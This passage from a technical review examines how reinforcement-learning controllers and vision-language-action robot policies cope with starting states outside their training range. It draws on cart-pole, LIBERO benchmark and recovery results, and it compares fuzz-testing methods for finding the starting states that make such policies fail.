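The game agent of Witty and colleagues made the opposite error. Its estimates were about right from the normal start but always too high in altered games and in games that others had begun. An alarm triggered by low estimates could therefore fail to go off when such an agent fails. A tester would have to check the estimates on unfamiliar states before relying on them.

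### A pole on a real cart

The best positive evidence comes from a much simpler system, a pole balanced on a motor-driven cart. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a small neural network in simulation to balance the pole. Each training episode started with all four state variables between −0.08 and 0.08, which for the angle is about 4.6 degrees either side of vertical. The episode ended if the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians (11.5 degrees) or the cart moved more than 0.2 metres from the centre.

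On the real cart, without further training, the controller brought the pole back upright in all five recorded runs after hand taps that pushed it up to about 14 degrees from vertical. This is three times the largest starting angle used in training. It is also beyond the angle at which training episodes ended, so the controller had no practice in recovering from such a lean.

One likely reason is that the problem stays almost the same at these angles. A larger lean needs a larger push in the same direction. The network is built from straight-line pieces, so its response can keep growing beyond the training range. A controller that has learned to respond correctly near the edge of that range may therefore still respond roughly correctly outside it.

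Tapping the pole during a run isn't quite the same as starting it at that angle. The controller reacts while the pole is still moving outward, so the cart may already be moving to catch it when the lean reaches 14 degrees. A pole released from rest at 14 degrees above a stationary cart could be harder to balance. Five runs is also a small sample. If each run counts as one trial, five successes in five runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence.

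Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same equipment, training range and 14-degree taps, so the two papers probably report the same experiments. The earlier paper adds that the cart recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other. The physics is symmetrical, so the network had learned to handle one side better than the other.

### Mapping the starts that a controller can stabilise

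The 2025 paper also tests many starting states in simulation. Xu and Tran first drew 5,000 starts from a box with cart positions up to 0.2 metres, angles up to 0.2 radians, and speeds up to 10 metres or radians per second. They then drew more starts around those that had succeeded, moving outward to find the limits of the region of attraction. A 40-second run counted as a success if the pole was within 0.05 radians of vertical in the last second and the cart never went more than 0.2 metres from the centre.

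The controller succeeded from 46,178 of 80,979 starts, or 57%. Almost all of these starts were outside the training region, which fills about 0.001% of the original box's volume. The later samples were concentrated around earlier successes, so the 57% is not the share of the box that the controller can stabilise.

The success rate includes unsolvable starts. A cart that starts at the centre at 10 metres per second would travel 0.2 metres in about 0.02 seconds, or two control steps, and probably no controller could stop it in time. Starts like this must account for some of the 43% failure rate, but the study doesn't measure how much.

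The map is more useful for comparing controllers from the same starts. Xu and Tran trained a second controller on a simplified model that left out friction and some of the motion's energy. When they tested it with the detailed physics, it succeeded from only 20% of the starts. On the real cart, it failed to keep the pole up in three of five runs, even though nobody tapped the pole. For this system, the accuracy of the training model mattered a lot, even close to the training starts.

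In the 2026 paper, Xu and Tran used the map to decide when a separate swing-up controller should hand over to the balancing controller. The limits were too strict, and the handover worked better with wider ones. A sampled region is therefore only a rough guide to where a controller works on the real machine. The swing-up controller can also take over again after a push that the balancing controller can't handle.

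### Does safety fail before performance?

A controller might complete its task from an unfamiliar start but break a safety limit on the way. A change in physics, rather than in starting state, caused one such failure in the cart experiments. The controller trained on the simplified model still balanced the pole in a simulation with the detailed model, but it let the cart swing past its 0.2-metre limit.

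In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with a simulated quadcopter. They trained neural networks, each to copy one of three teachers that flew the quadcopter to a given target. One teacher ignored safety, another avoided banned regions, and the third accounted for the worst possible outside forces. The researchers then measured how far each network's actions were from its teacher's, for both training targets and new ones.

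| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Prepares for pushes | 0.71 | 194.16 |

All three networks copied their teachers closely on the training targets. On new targets, the networks trained by the two safe teachers made errors about six and eight times as large as those of the network trained by the unsafe one.

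Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is harder to learn because it changes more sharply from one task to the next. They prove a version of this for linear systems similar to those in the theory of extrapolation above. Let K(Q) be the best controller for a task Q, where Q sets the cost of each deviation from the target. The Lipschitz constant, Lip(K), is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Under several technical conditions,

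Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

A and B have the same meaning as in that theory, and R sets the penalty on actions. The double bars denote the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the strongest natural motion, the strongest action and the least-penalised action are all in the same direction. The factor c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the safe problem is harder. In the simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe controller.

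This work is about new tasks, and every quadcopter flight began from the same hover. The result may partly carry over to new starting states because, in open air, flying to a target two metres to the right is physically the same problem as returning from two metres to the left. But the network receives different inputs in the two cases, and banned regions don't move with the target. The networks also learned by imitation, and the errors measure how far their actions differed from the teacher's, not how often the quadcopter broke a limit.

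The other studies don't show whether balancing or staying within the cart's limits fails first from new starting states either. Lan and colleagues counted only falls, and Xu and Tran combined both criteria in a single definition of success. To find out, a tester would need to record each type of failure separately in the same rollouts, with starts at increasing distances from the training region.

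### Stability, dimension and familiar states

The four robots in relay evaluation offer the fairest comparison of what makes generalisation easier, because the same methods were tested in the same way on each. Ant has by far the lowest failure rates, which Lan and colleagues attribute to its four legs making it hard to tip over. This agrees with the earlier finding that Ant soon settles into similar states from very different starts.

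The number of dimensions explains less about how often agents fail. Ant has eight motors, compared with six for Walker2d and three for Hopper, yet its agents fail much less often. More dimensions may still matter for an unstable robot. Humanoid has 17 motors and can run in many different postures, so two training runs are unlikely to produce the same posture.

A controller can extrapolate well even on an unstable system, such as a pole on a cart, which falls over without control. Extrapolation is easier in this case because the state has only four numbers and the same basic response works over a wide range of them. Falls early in training also help, because they expose the controller to many of the leans it later has to correct.

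Early falls are probably less useful to a humanoid. An untrained agent that starts from standing soon falls, so it is unlikely to reach full running speed in another agent's posture. By the time it can run, it has developed its own posture.

This suggests that overlap with the visited states matters more than distance from the training region. Witty and colleagues found some direct support for this in their game agent. They measured how far each test state was from the training states in the network's last layer, which holds the agent's most processed representation of the game. The agent did worst in the kinds of altered game whose states were furthest from the training states.

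The relay results are less clear. If agents trained by the same method visit more similar states, they should do better on each other's states than on those of agents trained by a different method. TD3 agents did so in Humanoid and Hopper but not in Walker2d, and SAC agents for Humanoid did slightly better on TD3 agents' states than on those of other SAC agents. A better test would be how failure changes with the distance between a stranger's state and the test agent's own states, but Lan and colleagues don't report this.

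When designers know the likely starting conditions, they can choose a training region that covers them. Gaudet and Furfaro (2021) did this for a simulated Moon lander in *Integrated Guidance and Control for Lunar Landing using a Stabilized Seeker*. Training descents began at altitudes of 2,000 to 2,200 metres and speeds of 40 to 50 metres per second, with the lander tilted up to 10 degrees from its intended attitude. The landing site also moved four times during each descent, by up to 10% of the remaining distance in each horizontal direction, which exposed the controller to sudden changes of course. These ranges make it easy to choose tests outside the training region, such as a descent that begins at 60 metres per second or with a tilt of 15 degrees.

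## How do robot manipulation policies cope with new starting positions?

Most manipulation policies do much worse from new starting positions, including many that almost never fail from the standard ones. The size of the drop depends on what has moved. One model succeeds in about nine in ten attempts when its arm starts in an unusual pose, but in only about two in ten when the object it must pick up is a few centimetres from its usual place.

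### Policies that learn from demonstrations

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action (VLA) models. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on large numbers of images and texts, and add a part that outputs arm and gripper movements. They then train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the commands. The model learns to give similar commands when it sees similar images. This is imitation learning, also called supervised fine-tuning when it is used to adapt an existing model. Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward for success. But most of the models tested from new starting positions learned by imitation alone.

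A reinforcement-learning controller can learn from its early failures, but a model that only copies successful demonstrations is trained only on states the demonstrator passed through. If the object is in the same place in every demonstration of a task, those demonstrations don't show the model what to do when the object is somewhere else. It has to generalize from other tasks or from earlier training on other robots.

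The standard test for these models is LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks each. In the Object suite, seven objects lie on a table, and the robot has to pick up the one named in the instruction and put it in a basket. That object's position barely changes across the 50 standard starting states, so a model could in principle get a near-perfect score by reaching for the same spot every time.

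### Moving the object by a few centimetres

Ide and colleagues tested five models on the Object suite, placing the named object in each of the 27 shifted positions that their main reference model could solve reliably. Each model made 60 attempts per position.

A VLA model predicts a sequence of actions from one set of camera images and carries out several of them before it processes new images. The table gives each model's success rates when it carries out its default number of actions between predictions and when it carries out ten.

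| Model | Default number of actions | Standard starts, default | Moved object, default | Standard starts, ten actions | Moved object, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 50 | 70.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 74.8% | 13.3% | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 50 | 87.2% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 30 | 99.0% | 22.3% | 97.8% | 22.1% |

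With ten actions between observations, X-VLA and π0.5 score almost the same from the standard starting positions but differ by 67.3 points when the object starts somewhere new. The 95% interval for this difference is 64 to 73 points and accounts for chance in the selection of the reference model. Ide and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second set of new positions, 4 to 8 cm from the usual one, and found a difference of 67.6 points.

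Even a small shift in starting position can make a model fail. In one task, filtering with the reference model left two starting positions, shifted by 4 cm and 8 cm. X-VLA succeeded in only one of 120 attempts from them, while π0.5 succeeded in 90%. In another task, where the only remaining position was shifted by 4 cm, X-VLA succeeded 73% of the time. Distance alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model will fail.

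SmolVLA-LP is a version of SmolVLA also trained on more varied scenes from LIBERO-Plus, an extension of LIBERO. It scored 61.0% with the moved objects, compared with 36.9% for SmolVLA, but still did far worse than from the standard starts.

All of these tests took place in simulation. Ide and colleagues also used another simulator, SimplerEnv, to check whether success with moved objects predicts how models rank on real robots. It predicted the ranking only as well as the standard score did.

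### How often the robot looks again

The simulated robot in LIBERO carries out 20 actions per second, so 50 actions take 2.5 seconds and ten take half a second. Observing the scene more often raised π0.5's success rate with moved objects from 40.2% to 89.5% without retraining. One likely reason is that a long movement planned from a single observation can end near an object in its usual place. If the object is somewhere else, the plan may be slightly off, and the model needs another observation to correct it.

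But taking new images more often did not help X-VLA, and it helped π0 more from the standard starting positions than when objects had been moved. It probably helps only if the model can use the new images to locate the object.

Executing fewer actions between observations can also make a policy perform worse. On LIBERO's long tasks, X-VLA's success rate fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when it executed five actions between observations instead of 30. A version of X-VLA tested with a different robot in SimplerEnv succeeded 94% of the time with 30 actions and never with five.

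The number of actions a policy carries out between observations can considerably change how policies compare. With moved objects, π0.5 leads X-VLA by 18 points when both use their default settings, but by 67 points when both carry out ten actions between observations. A tester who reports only the default results may mistake a poor choice of setting for a failure to generalise.

### How fine-tuning can narrow a policy

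Developers often adapt a general model to a particular job by training it further on demonstrations of that job. Ide and colleagues tested how this affects success from starting positions not covered by the demonstrations. They used a script to generate 200 demonstrations for each of three tasks, all from the standard starting positions, then trained π0.5 further on each task separately. The table shows success rates before and after this training, with the model taking five actions between observations.

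| Task | Standard starts, before | Standard starts, after | Moved object, before | Moved object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 0 | 97.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| Task 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 34.7% |
| Task 8 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 6.8% |

After the extra training, success with moved objects collapsed in all three tasks, even though the standard score did not fall and may have risen slightly. Ide and colleagues also tried six other training recipes, such as using only 50 demonstrations or freezing most of the network. Success with moved objects fell in every task with every recipe.

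Part of the loss could have come from a change in scaling. A VLA model rescales its inputs and outputs to a standard range, and fine-tuning recalculated that scale from the new demonstrations. Because the program never rotated the gripper, the new scale fixed the model's rotation at zero. Applying the new scale to the original π0.5, with no further training, lowered its success on task 5 by 47.5 points. However, when Ide and colleagues kept the original scale throughout, fine-tuning still lowered success by 47 to 92 points on the three tasks, so the training itself must have caused much of the loss.

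The type of demonstration made a large difference. When Ide and colleagues instead used LIBERO's own human demonstrations, success with moved objects fell by an average of only 6.6 points across all ten tasks, and the standard score fell by 0.9 points. π0.5 had already trained on those demonstrations, so a second round may have changed it very little. The program's movements were new to it and less varied. So although fine-tuning can cause a fall as large as the one from 93.3% to 34.7%, the typical fall may be much smaller.

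SmolVLA showed the same contrast. Its average success rate with moved objects hardly changed after fine-tuning on the human demonstrations, but fell to zero on two tasks and 3% on the third after fine-tuning on the program's demonstrations.

These losses resemble the habits that reinforcement-learning agents form along their usual path, although Ide and colleagues don't identify the mechanism.

### Changing the arm's starting pose

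A tester can also leave the objects alone and start the arm in a different pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. Some change the camera, lighting, background, instruction wording or object layout, some add noise to the images, and 1,550 change the arm's starting joint angles. These angle changes range from 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees.

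In the original results, ten models had success rates between 3.5% and 46.2% when the arm started in a new pose, although most of them scored above 90% on standard LIBERO. Fei and colleagues then trained one model on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new arm poses.

Several models have since done far better. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ABot-M0 on standard LIBERO alone, and it succeeded from 942 of the 1,550 new arm poses (60.8%). The highest score comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a world action model, a robot policy that also learns to predict future video. The paper also lists scores for many other models.

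| Model | Standard LIBERO | New arm pose |
|---|---|---|
| π0, original test | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| π0, later rerun | 91.3% | 40.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 44.5% |
| ABot-M0, as trained for *RoboSeed* | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 63.3% |
| ABot-M0, published version | 98.6% | 67.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 77.5% |
| X-VLA | 98.1% | 89.7% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 96.2% |

X-VLA succeeded from nearly 90% of the new arm poses. The task is therefore possible from most of them, so impossible starting poses can't explain the low scores of 2025.

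The table is less reliable as a ranking because its two results for π0 differ by 35 points, more than many of the models differ from each other. The two versions of ABot-M0 differ by seven points.

It is also unclear whether all the models had comparable training. *ΔWAM* describes its training data as "the official demonstrations", which could mean either LIBERO's own or the much more varied set from LIBERO-Plus. If it means the varied set, the model was trained on changes similar to those in the test.

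ΔWAM's overall success rate also doesn't match its scores for each type of change. Weighting those scores by the numbers of variants that Ma and colleagues list gives 82.8%, but the paper reports 87.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, almost exactly its reported 85.7%, so either ΔWAM's total or some of its individual scores are probably wrong.

A low score on a new arm pose in LIBERO-Plus can also be partly due to text added to the instruction. In about 85% of the variants, the benchmark adds technical settings to the end of the instruction, such as the camera view and the number of the starting state. When Ide and colleagues removed this text, the success rates of the two SmolVLA models rose by 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite. The success rates of the other eight models they tested changed by at most 8.2 points.

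### Absolute and relative positions

X-VLA is one of the best models in the table when its arm starts in a new pose, but it usually fails when the object has moved. Its output format may explain both results. X-VLA predicts absolute targets, which are points in space that the gripper should move to, whereas the other four models that Ide and colleagues tested with moved objects predict changes from the gripper's current pose.

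If a model has learned to send the gripper to a fixed point, the arm's starting pose matters little as long as the object is at that point. If the object moves, the gripper goes to the wrong place. A model that predicts changes in pose must output a different movement for each starting pose, so an unfamiliar starting pose can cause more errors.

Results from RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar set of tests for two-armed robots, fit this explanation. *ΔWAM* reports that when the arms started in new poses, X-VLA's success rate fell only from 65.6% to 65.2%, while π0.5's fell from 78.4% to 27.6%. But the models also differ in architecture and training, so a proper test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in the form of their output.

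Many policies also receive the robot's own position as an input. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested whether this should be an absolute position. Their robot arm moves on rails in front of the shelves of a mock convenience store. It has to pick up a fallen bottle and stand it upright. They trained three policies by imitation on 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours in total. The policies differ only in how they represent the position on the rails. If s_t is the position at step t and a_t is the target position that the policy chooses, the three versions are:

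- Absolute: the policy receives s_t and outputs a_t.
- Relative to the start of the episode: it receives s_t − s₀ and outputs a_t − s₀.
- No position input: it receives nothing about the rails and outputs targets relative to its position when it makes the prediction.

In the second version, every episode starts at zero, so a new starting position on the rails gives the policy the same two numbers as a familiar one. The policy therefore interpolates in these numbers instead of extrapolating, though the camera images may still look unfamiliar.

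| Rail position | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 5% | 0% |
| Relative to the start of the episode | 50% | 25% |
| No position input | 20% | 20% |

When the policy used absolute positions, the robot moved so dangerously in the new places that Alvarez and colleagues stopped the tests and recorded a score of zero. But this policy completed the task only once even in familiar places, so it had probably not learned the task properly, and its score is weak evidence about extrapolation. The demonstrations came from two sites where the distance between the rails and the shelves differed by a few centimetres, which may have made absolute positions harder to learn from.

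The other two policies are hard to tell apart in new positions. The policy without a position input made only 36 attempts, so the difference between 25% and 20% is about one attempt. Alvarez and colleagues also gave partial credit for each stage of the task, up to four points. The relative policy scored 2.94 in the new positions, compared with 2.56 for the policy without a position input. The tests in new positions also used unfamiliar types of bottle, so the rail position wasn't the only thing that changed.

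Absolute positions may help X-VLA in LIBERO-Plus because the arm starts somewhere new but the object stays in the same place, so an absolute target remains correct. They hurt in the shop test because the robot moves along the rails to reach a bottle in a new place, which makes the old target wrong. How to represent a robot's position therefore depends on which of these changes it will face.

### Starting in the middle of a task

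New starting positions can also result from a robot's own mistakes. *RoboRecover* contains 2,000 such states, half from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin. In these states, the robot may have lost its grip, approached the wrong object or knocked something over. Relay evaluation, by contrast, takes its states from successful runs.

On each platform, 200 of the states are for testing and the rest are for developing recovery methods. Of the 200 LIBERO test states, 42 come from the models' own failures, 127 come from runs where testers added random errors to the robot's first 150 movements, and 31 come from runs where a person deliberately steered the robot into trouble. The tested policy receives the original instruction, and its full time limit starts again.

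| Policy | Success from standard starts | Success from mid-task states |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |

UnifoLM scores highest from the standard starts, but its success rate falls to 48.00% from the mid-task states. π0.5 scores lower from the standard starts but recovers in 64.40% of attempts from the same mid-task states, 16.4 points more than UnifoLM (95% interval 9 to 24).

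The size of each drop is harder to interpret, because the testers kept only states of medium difficulty for a group of four policies, including these two. On RoboTwin, where they used the same rule, π0.5 succeeded 34.50% of the time from the standard starts and 32.60% from the mid-task states. Its standard score there was already low, and the rule excluded the hardest states.

The comparison also depends on which model's failures produced the starting states. On the 42 states from the models' own failures, UnifoLM and π0.5 recovered about equally often, 59.5% and 58.1% of the time. But 12 of these states came from π0.5's failures and only five from UnifoLM's, which puts π0.5 at a disadvantage. On the remaining 25, which came from two other models, π0.5 recovered 67% of the time and UnifoLM 55%. This suggests that π0.5 is better at recovering, although 25 states are too few to be sure.

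Most of the failures were avoidable, since at least one of the six policies succeeded at least once in 199 of the 200 LIBERO states. In a separate test, π0.5 started 30 steps before each chosen state, about 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual speed, and its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. This suggests that a short stretch of further mistakes can make recovery harder.

Recovering from a mistake seems to require a different ability from coping with an unusual scene. Across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos Policy succeeded 82.2% of the time and Fast-WAM 51.5%, but the two did about equally well from *RoboRecover*'s mid-task states.

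### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than imitation?

Practice exposes a robot manipulation policy to its own mistakes, which is a good reason to expect it to help the policy cope with new starting positions. However, the evidence for new starting positions in particular is still weak.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), Jijia Liu and colleagues compared models trained to imitate expert demonstrations with models trained by reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), summarise the result as showing that reinforcement learning can generalise better. Fei and colleagues report that the 2025 tests varied the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the background and the instruction. The advantage for new starting states alone could be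 larger or smaller than the overall advantage across these changes.

Reinforcement learning showed no advantage in LIBERO-Plus's tests of new arm poses. RIPT-VLA, a model trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded from 31.2% of them, compared with 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation. Both models had a 74.2% success rate when the layout of the objects changed, and RIPT-VLA did not do better in any other category. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and Fei and colleagues did not design it as a controlled test of training methods.

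*AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods in turn to the same model, which makes the effect of the added reinforcement learning easier to see. The model is a planner that chooses the robot's next skill based on the scene. A separate VLA model, which stayed unchanged, carries out each skill. The planner first learned from a larger planner's successful runs, and then trained with reinforcement learning.

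| Test | Original planner | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 18.1% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 19.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

LIBERO-PRO either swaps object positions or changes which object the robot must handle, so its overall score mixes new starting states with new goals. In LIBERO-Plus, the gains from reinforcement learning ranged from 2.2 points when the object layout changed to 7.0 points when the lighting changed. The gain for new arm poses fell within this range.

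Of the 10,030 variants, the planner solved 1,547 after reinforcement learning that it had failed after imitation, and failed 999 that it had previously solved. The net improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but reinforcement learning also gave the planner 2,304 additional practice episodes, and any further training might have produced some of the gain. Since the VLA model did not change, the gain came from better decisions about what to do next. The experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning would help a VLA model move the arm correctly from a new pose.

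Korniak and colleagues compared methods that all learn from the robot's own attempts, but in different ways. One imitates the successful attempts. The others also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and use it to choose actions or improve the policy. The methods with a critic did better on tasks the robot had not practised, including tasks with new scenes and new types of object. This suggests that practice alone is not enough, and that a model may generalise better if it also learns which actions led to failure. But a new scene or object changes much more than the starting position, so the advantage may not carry over to a familiar object in a new place.

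## Can automated search find the starting states that cause failure?

Automated search often finds failures faster than random testing, but it doesn't measure how often a policy fails. It uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next starting states. Most published searches have looked for rare failures under the environment's normal conditions, not for failures outside the training region.

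### Why random testing misses rare failures

If a policy fails from a share p of starting states, random testing needs 1/p rollouts on average to find one failure. That is 50 rollouts at a failure rate of 2% and 10,000 at a rate of 0.01%. In one recent study, random testing in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, completed 2,377 rollouts in 12 hours, or one every 18 seconds. At that speed, finding a failure takes about 50 hours on average if the rate is 0.01%, and about seven months if it is one in a million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) argues that standard evaluation can therefore create a false sense of safety.

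Search can find failures faster than random sampling if the failures lie close together. Suppose they fill one stretch covering 1/10,000 of the range of starts. If a tester knows of a neighbourhood that contains this stretch and covers 1/100 of the range, random starts from it will fail on average once in 100 rollouts instead of once in 10,000. Finding the neighbourhood is difficult because the tester needs some sign that a successful rollout came close to failing.

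### How fuzz testing works

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, comes from software engineering, where testers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, applied it to policies. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw starting states at random from the allowed range, run the policy from each, and store them in a pool.
2. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those with a high score.
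3. Mutate it by adding a small random change, and discard the result if it is not a valid state.
4. Run the policy from the mutated start.
5. Apply the oracle, a rule that decides whether the rollout failed, such as "the car hit something". Save the start if it did.
6. If the rollout didn't fail, add the mutated start to the pool if its return was lower than that of the original start, or if it led to unfamiliar states.

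The fuzzer repeats steps 2 to 6 until the time runs out, usually after 12 hours. It doesn't require the policy's weights or the environment's equations.

The score in step 2 is the sensitivity of a start s,

|R(s) − R(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where R is the return and Δ is a small random change. A high value means that a tiny change in the start makes a large difference, which may be a sign that failure is near. How well this works depends on the reward. In the cart-pole task, every successful rollout earns the same return, so the sensitivity is zero unless at least one of the two rollouts fails. A pole that almost fell looks no different from one that barely moved.

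For step 6, MDPFuzz estimates how typical a sequence of states is of earlier rollouts:

d = p(s₀) × Π p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t),

where the product Π runs over all the steps, and p is a probability density fitted to the states seen so far. A low d means that the sequence is unfamiliar.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found that this second part added little. They also found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, the pool stored the final states of rollouts instead of their starts. They rewrote the method and tested it on seven tasks with 5,000 rollouts each. A simpler fuzzer that ignored unfamiliarity found at least as many failures in every task, and MDPFuzz took more than twice as long in six of them.

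Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks. They tied with it in Lunar Lander, where a policy lands a simulated spacecraft and the search changes only the force that pushes the craft at the start. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures by trying 4 million evenly spaced forces. The policy failed on about 0.5% of them, and the failures were concentrated in certain areas, which should have helped the fuzzers. The researchers don't settle why the fuzzers only tied. At that failure rate, 5,000 random rollouts find only about 25 failures, so a small advantage would be hard to detect. The standard task draws its starting force from the same range that the search used, so these failures were inside the training range.

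### Five fuzzers and random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared random testing with an updated version of MDPFuzz and four other methods:

- CureFuzz, by He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, has a cheaper test of novelty. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction error is small for familiar states and large for new ones. CureFuzz favours starts with high novelty, a low return, or a final state that shifts a lot when the start changes slightly.
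- SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping a rollout early if its states so far are too similar to those of earlier rollouts.
- The generative method, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, creates test cases with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It favours cases that end in an unfamiliar final state.
- QDFuzz builds on Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. It sorts rollouts by how the policy behaved and looks for the lowest return within each type of behaviour, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same failure.

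Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*, instead stop rollouts early when their method predicts no failure. They found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than a recent fuzzer did in the same time.

Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours per task on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. They chose agents that rarely fail, because almost any method can find failures in a weak agent.

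| Task | Failures in 1,000 random tests | What the search changes | What counts as a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.1% | The car's starting position | Not reaching the hilltop within 200 steps |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 1.6% | 15 numbers that describe the ground ahead | Falling within 300 steps |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 63 numbers covering the route, the weather, the car's starting state and the other vehicles | A collision, or not arriving within 200 steps |

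Only the MountainCar search changes the starting state alone. The BipedalWalker search changes the terrain, and the CARLA search changes the car's starting state along with traffic and weather, so a crash in CARLA doesn't show that the car's starting state was the cause.

We also can't tell from the comparison how many crashes started outside the training region. BipedalWalker's obstacles are the same kinds as in the standard task. The standard MountainCar starts the car at rest within a narrow range of positions, but Kang and colleagues don't state how far from these starting states the search could go. To look for extrapolation failures, a tester would have to set the search limits wider than the training region and record whether each failure started inside or outside it.

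The limits set on starting states can strongly affect the results. He and colleagues tested a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, and the search changes their starting positions. The generative method found 185 crashes on average, compared with 85 for CureFuzz, but its crashes were mostly near the edge of the allowed area.

To exclude impossible tests, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a reference policy completed the task under the same conditions. Their reference policies failed in 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random tests on the three tasks. The filter may have excluded some solvable cases that the reference policies failed, most likely in CARLA.

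### Which method found the most crashes?

The table gives the average number of crashes that each method found in 12 hours and, in brackets, their share of all its rollouts.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
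| Generative method | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but on MountainCar it found only 2% more than random testing, which came second on both of the simpler tasks. Random testing spends no time choosing starts, so it had time for 626,885 MountainCar rollouts, compared with 446,376 for MDPFuzz and about 86,000 for CureFuzz. For a task with so few starting variables, a tester could also skip the search and map the failures with an even grid, as Mazouni and Gotlieb did for Lunar Lander.

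The time spent choosing starting states matters less when the simulator is slow. In CARLA, every method completed between about 1,900 and 2,400 rollouts, so the results depended mainly on which starting states each method chose. Random testing fell to fourth place. However, across the five runs, the standard deviation of the crash count was 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz, so a single run of either could easily find fewer crashes than random testing.

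On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz needed about 18 rollouts to find each crash, compared with 30 for MDPFuzz and 55 for random testing. But it found fewer crashes than either method because it completed far fewer rollouts in the time available.

These results reverse an earlier ranking. On BipedalWalker, He and colleagues had found 658 crashes with CureFuzz and 126 with MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues used a faster version of MDPFuzz, and they note that CureFuzz discards starts from its pool so quickly that it ran out within eight hours. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in all five runs, and its initial pool held 1,000 starts, so it may have stopped after finding one crash for each start.

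### Many crashes or many kinds of crash?

Even when a search finds many failures, most of them may be near-duplicates. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differed, so crashes from two almost identical starts counted separately. They therefore also clustered the crashes, once by test conditions and once by the agent's behaviour.

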